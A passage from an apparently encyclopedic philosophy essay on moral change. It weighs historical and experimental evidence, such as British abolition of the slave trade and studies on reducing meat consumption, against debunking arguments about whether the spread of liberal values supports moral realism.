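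Larger collections of studies have found smaller effects. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur 2025) combined 41 randomized studies, which tested 112 ways of getting people to eat less meat and other animal products on about 87,000 people. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If half of all meals contain meat, an effect of that size would reduce the share to roughly 46.5 percent. The drop at Riverside, from 52 to 45 percent, was about twice as large. Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of only 0.03. After Green and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the overall average was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the discussion under an online summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a member of the team says that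 the original papers reported 95 of the 112 results as statistically null, and that many studies were too small to detect a modest effect.

Diet is a severe test, however, because someone convinced that eating meat is wrong may go on eating it if she likes it and her family cooks it. Moral change, in the sense of a shift in people's views, doesn't require a change in behavior, and at Riverside opinions changed about twice as much as purchases. So there is fair evidence that reading and discussing an argument can change some people's moral opinions, at least for a few weeks and on a subject where many are already wavering. Nobody has shown that it could do the same where nearly everyone is committed to the opposite view, as most white Southerners were in 1850.

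### Why history is a poor substitute for an experiment

The other kind of evidence, which Rehren and Blunden call the specific line, comes from particular historical changes. Kumar and Campbell argue that people's knowledge of a group and their moral views both improved, and that consistency reasoning best explains the connection.

Rehren and Blunden object that the connection has to hold for individuals. Imagine a town of 100 people in which 30 learn what happens on slave ships and 30 turn against the slave trade. If they are the same 30 people, learning may have changed their minds. If they are 30 different people, those who turned against the trade can't have reasoned from facts they hadn't learned. Surveys before and after would show the same rise in knowledge and opposition in both cases, and historians rarely have records that would distinguish them.

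Even with such records, the order of events might be unclear. People who meet members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against that group, but they may seek out these meetings because their prejudice has already faded. A third factor may also cause both the increase in contact and the decline in prejudice. Growing prosperity, for example, might make people both more curious about strangers and kinder to them.

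Finally, facts can change a person's view without any reasoning about consistency, as when someone hears how slaves lived and feels pity or shame. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and encouraging empathy, and less by increasing knowledge. The lack of reasoning about consistency matters less for justification than for Kumar and Campbell's model, since pity for people who really are suffering is a response to a fact that counts against slavery.

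Rehren and Blunden think case studies can't establish direct causation until researchers have far better data, and they consider experiments more promising. Few claims about the causes of any large historical event would meet their standards, but historians still rule out some explanations.

### Britain's abolition of the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when British ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than any other country's. Historians have argued about the reasons ever since.

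In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams gave an economic explanation of British abolition. He argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for British industry, which later no longer needed slavery. In his account, the old sugar islands declined after American independence. French planters undersold them, and by 1807 the islands were producing more sugar than they could sell. Manufacturers also resented the duties that protected West Indian sugar from competition. Williams gave the abolitionists some credit, but he thought they succeeded because powerful economic interests had turned against the planters.

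If Parliament abolished the slave trade only because profits were falling, abolition is little evidence of whether the trade was wrong, since Parliament would have acted on its economic interests either way. On a weaker version of this explanation, falling profits only removed a reason for defending the trade, without pushing anyone towards abolition. People who had been unable to judge the question fairly would then have become better able to do so, just as a judge can try a company's case more fairly after selling her shares in it.

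Seymour Drescher attacked the economic explanation in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. He used trade figures to argue that the West Indies accounted for at least as large a share of British commerce around 1807 as before the American Revolution. The slave trade was still profitable, and Britain had recently captured Trinidad and parts of Guiana, which had fertile land that needed labor. Drescher gave more weight to public opinion. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Other historians have since revived part of Williams's case. David Ryden, for example, argues that a glut of sugar just before 1807 weakened the planters' resistance. That might explain why abolition came in that year, but not why so many people had petitioned against the trade fifteen years earlier.

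Drescher's reply removes one reason for thinking that the change was unreliable, without showing that it was reliable. The petitioners' sacrifice is also easy to exaggerate. The nation may have acted against its interests, but a weaver who signed in Manchester owned no slave ships and risked little beyond higher prices for sugar and cotton. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a Liverpool merchant's would have been.

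Thomas Haskell proposed a different link between capitalism and abolition in a two-part 1985 article. He thought that markets changed how people reasoned, regardless of how they affected anyone's interests. Merchants had to keep promises, plan years ahead and consider how their decisions affected people far away. According to Haskell, a person feels obliged to help a stranger only if four conditions hold: she believes that helping strangers is right, she sees herself as causally involved in the stranger's suffering, she knows a way to stop it, and that way is so familiar that failing to use it would feel like a choice. People had professed the first belief in church for centuries, and markets helped to supply the other three conditions.

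In a 1791 pamphlet, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving up sugar for 21 months. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people stopped buying West Indian sugar.

On Haskell's account, people came to see, correctly, that their purchases helped to keep slavery going. This counts in favor of the change, but the account explains why people acted on a moral belief better than why they held it. A wider sense of responsibility can also lead people to support bad causes, as when missionaries went abroad to stamp out customs that harmed nobody. And the account does not easily explain the Netherlands, which was as commercial as any country in Europe but never had a comparable movement, and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

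Britain's actions after 1807 are also evidence, since its navy spent some sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost Britain, on average, nearly 2 percent of national income a year. Most of the economic cost came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, and only a small part from ships and crews. David Eltis, who counted costs more narrowly, estimated that Britain spent about as much on suppression between 1816 and 1862 as it had earned from the slave trade in the same number of years before 1807.

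Such figures make it hard to believe that Britain was simply pursuing profit. They are weaker evidence about the 1807 vote, because nobody who voted then knew what the cost would be. Once Britain had left the slave trade, its planters also had a selfish reason to want their foreign rivals cut off from new slaves. And from 1846 Parliament phased out the duties that had kept out slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, so British families bought that sugar while the navy was trying to stop ships from carrying slaves to the plantations that grew it.

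Kaufmann and Pape credit the campaign against the slave trade to religion more than to a general concern for humanity. They argue that Protestant Dissenters wanted to cleanse a corrupt nation and had enough political influence to make governments listen. This motive could lead people to the truth about slavery, but it could just as well lead them to other conclusions. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1787 that God had given him two great objects, the suppression of the slave trade and the reformation of manners. The second included prosecuting people for swearing and for trading on Sundays.

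Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, reports Kwame Anthony Appiah's view that a desire for honor helped turn ordinary people against Atlantic slavery and end foot-binding in China. Heng notes that honor also sustains the killing of women in Pakistan.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they are compatible with Anderson's view that resistance by slaves corrected their owners' bias. A reader's reply to the online essay *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* combines them by suggesting that economic conditions limit which moral views people can afford to act on, while ideas influence what they choose within those limits. For Britain, this seems more plausible than a purely economic explanation, but it doesn't settle whether most of the people who held the ideas reached them by reasoning.

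### When a few people reason and many follow

In 1785 Clarkson, then a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account he wanted only to win. He did win, but what he read while preparing the essay horrified him. On the road to London he got off his horse, sat down, and decided that if the essay was true, someone should end the slave trade. He spent much of his life collecting evidence against it.

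Argument and evidence clearly changed Clarkson's mind. Reasoning was a direct cause of the change in Britain if his readers weighed the same evidence, and an indirect one if they signed petitions because their minister or neighbors did. Reasoning can also fail to spread. The essay on moral philosophy gives the example of Jeremy Bentham, who wrote against the criminalization of sodomy but never published his arguments.

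A moral change can be reliable even if most people merely followed others, though debunkers may think otherwise. It depends on how the view spread. Suppose that thinkers like Clarkson accept 90 out of 100 true moral claims and 30 out of 100 false ones, and that fashion spreads a third of the claims they accept, regardless of which are true. Society then adopts 30 true claims and 10 false ones. Three quarters of its new views are true, the same proportion as among the thinkers, even though hardly anyone else has reasoned about them. But suppose instead that powerful people promote convenient falsehoods, so that of the claims the thinkers accept, a sixth of the true ones and half of the false ones spread. Society then adopts 15 of each, and its adoption of a view is no longer evidence that the view is true.

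The example leaves out rival thinkers. Britain had capable writers who defended the slave trade, so a historian would also need to know why Clarkson's side won over the public and theirs did not. The petitions of 1792 can't settle this because, although their drafters gave reasons for ending the trade, hardly anyone recorded why the hundreds of people who signed each one did so.

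## Whether agreement on liberal values is evidence that they are correct

Nobody can recover each British petitioner's reasons, but slavery became illegal worldwide, and views on torture, war and the status of women changed in the same few centuries. Some philosophers think this wider pattern is evidence about morality itself.

The debate grew out of what Sharon Street called, in 2006, a Darwinian dilemma for moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of our attitudes. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their own children. This influence either has some relation to independent moral truths or has none. If it has none, only a remarkable coincidence could have brought our values close to the truth. If it has one, realists must say that our ancestors left more descendants partly because they could grasp moral truths. Street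 thinks a better scientific explanation is that parents who cared for their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not caring for children is good. She concludes that moral truths do not exist independently of our attitudes.

### Huemer's argument from history

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, replies that debunkers cannot explain why societies have become more liberal, which he considers the most important fact about the history of moral thought. By liberalism he means a broad outlook of recognizing people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of the individual, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal in this sense.

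Huemer reports that in "primitive" societies, other people caused between 10 and 30 percent of deaths. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval governments executed people for gossip or for stealing cabbages, and tortured suspects until they confessed. Slavery went from widely accepted to illegal in every country within about two hundred years. Women began to get the vote around 1920. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and by 2010 about half were.

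Huemer considers three ways evolution might explain the spread of liberal values. If these values helped people leave more descendants, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they didn't help, natural selection cannot explain why they spread at all. If they began to help only recently, liberals must have been having more children than their opponents, and there is no sign of that. White Americans turned against segregation in the 1960s, for example, but not because segregationists had stopped having children. The third possibility is that everyone may have genes that make people illiberal when life is insecure and liberal when it is comfortable. But Huemer points out that aristocrats, who lived comfortably, were the ones oppressing everybody else.

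Culture changes faster than genes, but explaining the modern view of slavery by modern culture leaves open why the culture changed. Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win a war, but that doesn't explain why Brazil freed its slaves too. The rise of industry might explain why slavery ended, but it hardly explains why torture did. Huemer thinks that if each change has a separate explanation, it is an enormous coincidence that they all fit one coherent outlook. His own explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this.

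Huemer doesn't suppose that anyone sees moral truths very clearly. He thinks that at any time a few people are somewhat less biased than the rest, and that even they can move only a short way from the views around them. In 1689, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once most people accepted Locke's position, it was easier for others to go further. Huemer expects these reformers to win in the long run, because they reason better than their opponents and are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders.

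This lets him answer the worry that people merely inherit their view of slavery. He compares inheriting it to trusting scientists about the age of the Earth, which gives people knowledge even though trusting the local experts would have misled them in most societies. Similarly, a woman who learned at six to condemn slavery can know that it is wrong if her society reached that view reliably.

Huemer believes that moral facts cause nothing, so when he connects slavery's injustice to its abolition, he means that the injustice made abolition predictable. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then anyone who knew that slavery was unjust could have predicted its end.

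That prediction depends on the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and Huemer's account of the reformers gives it little support. Clever and influential people have defended every practice on his list. Aristotle defended slavery, and so did Calhoun, a Yale graduate who became vice president. Many of slavery's most determined opponents were slaves, who had almost no influence on polite opinion. Sauer adds in *Moral Teleology* that people have long been able to reason and influential people have long argued against bias, so Huemer needs to explain why the liberal changes came only recently.

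### How well the trend holds up

The length and breadth of the trend toward liberal values matter to Huemer's argument. He says the trend has lasted for millennia and reached virtually every country, but later research supports a narrower claim.

His figures for early violence come from sixteen archaeological sites and seven peoples whom anthropologists studied, and other researchers have disputed how typical these are. José María Gómez and colleagues used the family tree of mammals in a 2016 *Nature* paper to estimate that about 2 percent of deaths among the earliest humans were killings by other humans. They found a similar level in prehistoric bands and tribes, and much higher levels in some later periods. If they are right, violence rose for a long time before it fell. The evidence that Europe's murder rate has fallen since the Middle Ages is stronger, and the United Nations put the rate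 in 2021 at 2.2 per 100,000 people.

Laws on slavery and torture have changed more than practice has. No country now recognizes a legal right to own people, but the legal scholars Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain found in 2020 that 94 of the 193 UN member states had no criminal law against slavery. Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had received reports of torture or other ill-treatment from 141 countries over the previous five years.

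Huemer's data on democracy end in 2010, when he thought democracy looked "poised to take over the globe". The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. This reversal makes the two-century trend towards democracy look less inevitable, though it doesn't cancel it.

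Huemer also struggles to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved away from liberal values. But continental European courts adopted torture as a method of investigation in the thirteenth century, and European merchants built up the Atlantic slave trade after slavery had largely died out in England and France. Huemer himself mentions, when setting out his opponents' case, that ancient Greeks were more accepting of homosexuality than many Christian and Muslim communities are today.

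The remaining trend is about 250 years old and is clearest in laws and in what people are willing to defend in public. It is still large enough to need an explanation, but it is short enough that something peculiar to the period, such as industry, mass literacy or world trade, could have caused it. Such a cause could not explain a trend that had lasted for millennia.

### Linked changes and shared experience

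The coincidence Huemer describes is striking only if the changes were independent. Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that they were not. Opposition to slavery and opposition to racism were linked from the start. American campaigners for racial equality and for women's rights both appealed to rights, even when they did not support each other. Countries also influenced one another through imitation, pressure and negotiation.

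How strongly moral change supports Huemer's theory depends on how independent the changes on different issues were. Huemer lists nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonization. Suppose that all nine were bound to move in a liberal direction if liberalism is correct, and that otherwise each was equally likely to move either way. If the nine were independent, the chance of their all becoming more liberal by luck would be 1 in 512, and someone who had given Huemer's theory a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.998. But if one underlying process moved all nine together, the chance would be 1 in 2, and she should raise it only to 0.67. The real changes were partly independent, and nobody knows to what degree.

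Hopster's clearest example of a joint change is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 with 48 votes in favor, none against and eight abstentions (the Soviet bloc, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa). The 48 governments did not reach this agreement independently, since they had negotiated the text together soon after a war in which all of them had seen what a violent and racist regime could do. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

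Countries also became more alike in wealth, technology and education, and similar problems often have similar solutions. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people recognized slavery as morally doubtful long before abolition. Abolitionists succeeded only after wage labor gave them a workable alternative to point to. This explanation fits the timing better than Huemer's account, which implies that seeing that slavery is wrong should have been the decisive step.

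Hopster's account explains why so many issues and countries moved together better than why they moved toward liberalism. He admits that mutual influence does not explain the direction, since people can conform to any values. To explain the direction, he relies on the lessons of the world wars, the demand for consistency, and the idea that liberal values help strangers cooperate in a connected world. But world trade does not always promote liberal values, since demand for sugar and cotton made slavery in the Americas larger than it had ever been.

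Sauer tries to explain the direction of moral change by an older cause, following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich argues that the medieval Church broke up the clans of western Europe by banning marriage between cousins and other relatives. People who could no longer rely on their kin learned to trust strangers and to think of themselves as individuals, and liberal institutions grew out of these habits. Henrich does not appeal to moral facts, and his explanation helps show why the change began where it did. But western Europeans had lived in small families for centuries by the time they were shipping slaves across the Atlantic, so the habits alone did not make them liberal.

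### Self-interest and safer societies

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, gives a simpler explanation of why values have become more liberal. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed and killed, so they push for liberal rules whenever they have the power.

In his history, liberalism is partly a return to the way nomadic foragers lived. They shared meat and, as far as anthropologists have recorded, never let one grown man give orders to another. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that their ancestors had lived under dominant males, as chimpanzees do, until the weaker men banded together against them. Farming then made much larger populations possible. Large societies needed leaders, and societies with armies destroyed or absorbed their neighbors. Peasants could not resist a king as easily as a few dozen foragers could resist a bully, so majorities took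 thousands of years to regain some of what they had lost.

Cofnas therefore doubts that less violence means better values. The American murder rate fell by about half after the early 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans had come to disapprove of murder more strongly. A Yanomamö man from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but could not trust their enemies to stop. People in that position already know that war is horrible, but they need someone to enforce a peace.

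(Cofnas's evidence on early violence has problems too. The most violent people on his list of hunter-gatherers are the Jivaro of South America, for whom he gives 59 percent of male deaths as due to war, but the Jivaro live largely by growing manioc.)

Self-interest most easily explains why people with some power win better treatment for themselves. The American revolutionaries declared that all men are created equal, yet many of them kept slaves. In Massachusetts, an enslaved woman named Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the new state constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries did not see that their principle covered her, if they were responding to a moral truth about equality. Huemer could answer that, like Locke, they saw only part of a truth. Cofnas and Huemer therefore both expect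 equality to spread in stages, so the fact that it did does not favor either view.

Huemer and Cofnas differ more over people who have no power to demand anything. On Huemer's account, we should expect concern to extend to foreigners as people recognize that everyone is equal. Cofnas notes that it has not extended far. The United States was spending less than 1 percent of its federal budget on foreign aid when he wrote, and 57 percent of likely voters in a 2017 poll thought that was too much. This supports Cofnas, though Huemer can say that the process is unfinished.

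Cofnas appeals to empathy to explain the moral changes that self-interest does not. People who live in safety have less reason to fear others, and they become more sensitive to violence because they rarely see it. Europeans once watched criminals burn at the stake, then watched hangings, then moved the hangings indoors, and in many countries abolished them. Cofnas thinks that empathy does not track moral truth, because it evolved through the benefits of helping relatives and people who returned favors. His argument fits Kahane's schema, with self-interest and empathy as the causes that do not track the truth.

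Cofnas's treatment of empathy is the weakest part of his argument. Natural selection also gave us eyes because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and eyes still respond to what is in front of them. A reader of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* who pitied slaves was right that slaves suffered. She also needed the premise that their suffering mattered. Cofnas can try to debunk that premise on evolutionary grounds, but then he is relying on Street's argument, and the history of liberalism adds nothing to it.

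Cofnas concludes that if people would have become more liberal whether or not there are independent moral truths, the fact that they did is not evidence for or against those truths. He does not claim to have refuted realism. His conclusion follows if his explanation is complete, but it seems likely to cover only part of the change, and the rest could still be evidence for Huemer's view.

### Agreement for the right reasons

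In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan argues that we shouldn't infer truth from agreement without first finding out how people came to agree. He is mainly responding to Michael Smith, who argued in 1994 that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people were converging on moral truths. Hassan replies that agreement supports moral realism only if people reached it for good reasons. He calls other causes "arational".

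Some of these causes operate during an argument. A speaker may persuade people by charm or good looks, or people may give in because they don't want to stand out. Hassan cites an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936, in which people in a dark room judged how a spot of light was moving. Their answers differed widely when they were alone but converged when they were in groups. The light was not moving at all, so the answers the groups converged on were false.

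Other arational causes can produce agreement without argument. People around the world now wear the same brands of sneakers, but nobody takes this as evidence that those brands are the correct ones to wear. Members of a football team want to wear the same color and may not care which. Rulers can also give people a financial incentive to agree. Hassan mentions the tax that Islamic states levied on non-Muslims, and the wealth that helped to draw Scandinavian nobles to Christianity.

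Agreement among scientists could also have such causes, but Hassan thinks this is unlikely because scientists who disagree, unlike people who disagree about morals, usually accept the same methods for settling their dispute.

Hassan is right that Huemer needs the history as well as the outcome. But his examples explain why people agree better than they explain why people agree on liberalism in particular. For example, a team that only wants to match could pick any color. To explain why views moved toward liberalism, Hassan suggests genealogies such as Nietzsche's, in which equality spreads because it protects the weak. He doesn't argue that any of them is true, because he thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the inference to moral truth.

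That standard is too easy to meet. Jurors might have agreed on a verdict because the foreman was handsome, but that possibility hardly weakens the verdict without some reason to think it happened. We have poor evidence about what moved most people in past moral changes, so neither Huemer nor a debunker can assume that the evidence favors him. Hassan also limits his conclusion to ordinary people's morality and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence.

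Sauer goes further and denies that there has been a convergence to explain. He thinks people everywhere have always shared the same basic values, such as fairness and care for their families, so they never deeply disagreed. He also thinks that if there were independent moral facts, there should be more disagreement, because experts would have made discoveries that baffled everyone else, as physicists have. But even if Aristotle and Frederick Douglass shared some basic values, they disagreed about whether one person may own another, and Sauer's view leaves out this change, which Huemer wanted to explain.

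### Whether self-interest can lead to moral truth

Cofnas assumes that self-interest does not track moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, replies that this depends on what moral truth is. Huemer's "robust" realism treats moral facts as basic facts, separate from anything people want. Arvan agrees that Cofnas has an answer to Huemer's argument for such facts. But other realists, in a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, hold that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their own ends in the long run. If they are right, people who pursue their interests intelligently are already moving toward moral truth.

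Philosophers in this tradition have tried to show that self-interested reasoning leads to liberalism. David Gauthier argued that people who compete for scarce goods need protection from harms that markets fail to prevent, such as pollution. He thought they could get it only by cooperating on terms that others would freely accept, which would have to be fair. Arvan argues that because people know so little about their own futures, a prudent person plans as if she might turn out to be any of her possible future selves. She therefore avoids lying, stealing and killing, which often end in disaster for those who do them, and learns to balance her own interests fairly against other people's.

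On this view, the history Cofnas describes vindicates liberalism. Oppressed people had an interest in freedom, and by resisting they gave their oppressors an interest in granting it. Arvan compares this to physics, where every object that moves as the law of gravity predicts helps to confirm the law.

If historians found that self-interest drove the spread of liberal values, that would confirm a theory about how people behave. Cofnas already accepts that theory but denies that the behavior has anything to do with moral truth. The finding would support liberalism as the correct morality only for someone who already thinks morality is a matter of long-term interest.

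The idea that morality is only long-term self-interest also has a well-known difficulty. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone. A Virginia planter who died rich and respected in 1750 lost nothing by owning slaves. Abolition may have benefited his descendants, but that gave him a reason to free his slaves only if he cared more about his descendants than about his income. On this theory, he might have done nothing wrong, and most people would sooner reject the theory than accept that.

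Andrés Luco avoids this problem by tying moral truth to everyone's well-being. In his 2019 account, as summarized by Arvan, moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate. It does this by judging what impartially promotes well-being among any number of people who deal with one another. Such judgments tend to favor emancipation. Luco also holds that moral facts are natural facts, which scientists can study and which can cause things. Suppose slavery is wrong because it harms slaves' well-being. That harm made slaves run away, rebel and describe what had happened to them, which helped change other people's minds. Part of what made slavery wrong would then also have helped end it, a much more direct connection than Huemer can offer.

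Arvan asks why people ought to do what moral thinking evolved to do. Our liking for sugar also evolved because it was useful, but nobody has a duty to eat sweets. Arvan thinks Luco can answer only that promoting well-being is a basic duty, which brings back Huemer's kind of fact, or that it is in people's interest, which is Arvan's own view. Luco might reject this choice. Many naturalists think that being wrong just is being harmful in certain ways, as water just is H₂O, and that no further fact is needed. Critics since G. E. Moore have doubted that any natural fact could by itself settle what people ought to do.

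### The contingentist dilemma

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, turns Huemer's history against Huemer's own kind of realism. Leffler accepts that societies have made moral progress toward liberal values and that genes cannot explain a change so fast. But if genes did not produce the change, then social and psychological influences such as conformity and bias must have done much of the work, and realists have to explain how these could have led people to the truth. The argument, which Leffler calls a "contingentist dilemma", has the same shape as Street's:

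1. Contingent influences shape our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences have some relation to the moral facts or they have none.
3. If they have none, they have almost certainly led our attitudes away from the facts.
4. If they have one, they tend to give us knowledge of the facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to include this.
5. So we do not know the moral facts.
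6. If we do not know the moral facts, non-naturalism is false.
7. So non-naturalism is false.

Non-naturalism here means Huemer's view that moral facts are independent of us and cause nothing, and that we know some of them through rational intuition. Leffler calls an influence "contingent" if it may affect our attitudes without making them reliably match such facts. This differs from the idea that a society could easily have ended up with another view.

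With that definition, the third premise is hard to deny, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Leffler defends it by comparing Huemer's explanation of progress with those of social scientists. One might propose, for example, that trade makes countries more peaceful by making them think better of each other. Researchers can test this by checking whether peace follows trade. Huemer's account adds facts that cause nothing and a faculty for perceiving them, and it does not predict when or where anyone will perceive one. A reformer's false intuition would look just like a true one, to her and to everyone else.

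Huemer's best reply is that mathematical facts, like moral facts, don't cause anything, and people still know them. Mathematicians know, for example, that there is no largest prime number. But mathematicians have proofs, which anyone with the training can check, and they nearly always end up agreeing about whether a proof works. The comparison shows that people could know moral facts that cause nothing. To show that they do, Huemer would need an equivalent of proof in ethics.

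The sixth premise is also weaker than it looks, since there could be moral facts that nobody knows. Leffler includes it because most non-naturalists, including Huemer, want to say that we know some moral truths. Someone who gave up that claim could still hold that there are moral facts.

The dilemma isn't a problem for people who think moral facts are closely connected to human life. If slavery is wrong because of the suffering it causes, then social influences can lead people to the truth in ordinary ways, for example when former slaves publish their stories. The same is true if its wrongness depends on what people would think after full reflection, because discussion and new information can bring them closer to that. Leffler counts both views as "moderate" and thinks they explain moral progress better than non-naturalism does. The argument also assumes that the change was progress, so it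 is of no use to someone who doubts that.

Cutter, in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, suggests that realists who think moral facts cause nothing could also give up the assumption that nature is indifferent to value. Axiarchism is the view that the natural world exists, and has certain basic features, because it is good that it does. If this is true, it would be less surprising if evolution and history had led people toward moral truth. Some versions involve God and others do not, but accepting any of them is a large commitment for someone who only wanted to explain why slavery is wrong.

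### Why one history can support opposite verdicts

Most of these philosophers could agree on the same history of abolition. Slaves suffered and resisted, others learned about it and pitied them, wage labor offered an alternative, and governments copied one another's laws. They would still disagree about whether this history supports the view that slavery is wrong.

Luco holds that the suffering at the start of the history is part of what makes slavery wrong, so people who responded to it were responding to a moral fact. Arvan thinks the slaves' resistance matters because it made a fair arrangement serve their owners' interests. Huemer holds that wrongness is not one of the causes. Unless some of the people involved also had a reliable intuition that slavery is wrong, their pity and their interests would have led them to the right answer by luck. A planter who believed that God had made some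 people to serve others could accept every event in the history and conclude that pity had misled people.

Debunkers who say that pity or self-interest does not track moral truth, and opponents who say that it does, both rely on a theory of what moral truth is. Arguments about such theories have to rest on something other than the history of moral change.

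## Whether it matters that history could have gone otherwise

Someone who has settled on a theory of moral truth may still be troubled that she could easily have believed something else. If a few eighteenth-century campaigners had died young, she might now live among slaveholders and see nothing wrong with slavery. Philosophers call a society's moral view contingent when the society could easily have ended up with a different one. Contingency differs from unreliability, though the two are easily confused, because a society can reach a view by luck through a reliable process or inevitably through an unreliable one.

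| | The view could easily have been different | The view was almost bound to arise |
|---|---|---|
| **The process tracks the truth** | Clarkson happened to enter an essay competition, and went on to collect evidence that turned many Britons against the slave trade. | Parents everywhere see that neglected infants suffer, and conclude that it is wrong to neglect them. |
| **The process does not track the truth** | After 1555 German princes chose their subjects' religion, and with it whether people thought it a sin to eat meat on Fridays. | Early kings controlled most of what people heard about kings, and their subjects came to believe that they owed them obedience. |

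Clarkson's luck did not weaken the evidence he collected, just as Kekulé's dream did not weaken the evidence for the benzene ring.

Luck matters to someone who can't tell which process produced her view. Suppose a society has a one in ten chance of holding an open inquiry, after which it accepts a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. Otherwise it follows custom and accepts any claim with probability 0.5, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5 can raise it to 0.75 if she knows that her society accepted the claim after an inquiry, however unlikely the inquiry was. If she knows only that her society accepts the claim, she can raise it only to 0.53. So she has more reason to find out whether the inquiry took place than to worry that history could have gone otherwise.

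### Beliefs that people owe to their upbringing

G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and became a leading defender of equality, so he worried about his politics as well as the philosophy he had learned at Oxford. In lectures published in 2000, he imagined identical twins separated at birth, one raised Presbyterian and the other Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before, and neither gives way. Then each realizes that if they had swapped homes, they would have swapped religions. Cohen thought this should make it harder for them to keep their convictions. Yet most people who realize such things about themselves keep believing, as he did, and he was reluctant to call them all irrational.

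People often cite the influence of upbringing, together with the number of conflicting moral doctrines, as a reason for tolerance. The philosopher George Sher asked what these facts mean for someone deciding what to do. For example, a woman in Ohio in 1851 might find a runaway slave at her door. Her neighbor from Virginia thinks hiding the man would be theft, and she knows she would probably think so too if she had her neighbor's upbringing. Sher considered this combination of contingency and controversy a serious challenge to the authority of her moral judgment.

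It also challenges her neighbor's judgment, and she can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because turning the man away would also be acting on a moral view. Vavova's rule about irrelevant influences requires her to compare the two upbringings without assuming that hers was better, and she may be able to do that. If people in the town where she grew up could listen to former slaves speak and people in her neighbor's hometown could not, she and her neighbor are not in the position of Cohen's twins.

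In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan uses "genealogical anxiety" to mean the fear that a belief's contingent origins will discredit it, and she criticizes Bernard Williams's attempt to relieve that fear. Williams thought that history can vindicate an outlook only if people who held the earlier outlook also had reason to see the change as an improvement. Newtonian physicists had reason to accept Einstein's theory, which explains why Newton's theory works so well in familiar cases. Defenders of the old French monarchy had no such reason to accept equal rights, because they didn't share the aims that equal rights served. Williams concluded that liberals may have prevailed without winning an argument.

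Srinivasan objects that Williams compares physics with its closest ancestor but liberalism with a distant rival. People who explained nature by supernatural forces often had no reason, within their own outlook, to accept physics, while liberals who supported empire did have reason to turn against it. By a consistent standard, then, a planter who could not have been argued out of slavery on his own terms discredits the modern view no more than a stubborn believer in spirits discredits physics.

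### Mogensen's proposal

Cohen's twins have each learned that their religion depended on chance, but each has also met someone just like themselves who disagrees. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposes that if contingency ever gives people reason to revise a belief, it does so because of disagreement. He considers two difficulties and thinks his proposal can deal with both. Some unsettling cases seem to involve no disagreement, and if disagreement alone explains the reason to revise, it is unclear why it should matter that an arbitrary influence caused the belief.

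Learning that arbitrary influences led people to different moral views can matter because it removes a reason for dismissing those who disagree. Suppose twin sisters disagree about a moral question. If one knows only that they disagree, she may suppose that her sister has reasoned badly. Once she learns that the difference comes from their upbringing, she can no longer dismiss her sister's view on that ground.

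Cases without disagreement are harder. Hardly anyone today defends slavery, but suppose it could easily have survived and that most people alive in that case would have defended it. Those people never existed, so it seems odd to say that they disagree with us. But the philosopher Thomas Kelly pointed out that a tyrant could end a dispute by killing everyone on one side, and the survivors' agreement would be no reason for confidence. It would be strange if their agreement became a reason for confidence because the tyrant had prevented the dissenters' births instead of killing them.

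But if every possible dissenter counted, nobody could be confident of any belief, because we can always imagine someone who rejects it. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (Klenk 2018) describes the different limits that defenders of the proposal set. Tomas Bogardus thinks a merely possible disagreement matters if it could easily have been real, while Mogensen thinks it matters if its absence is arbitrary.

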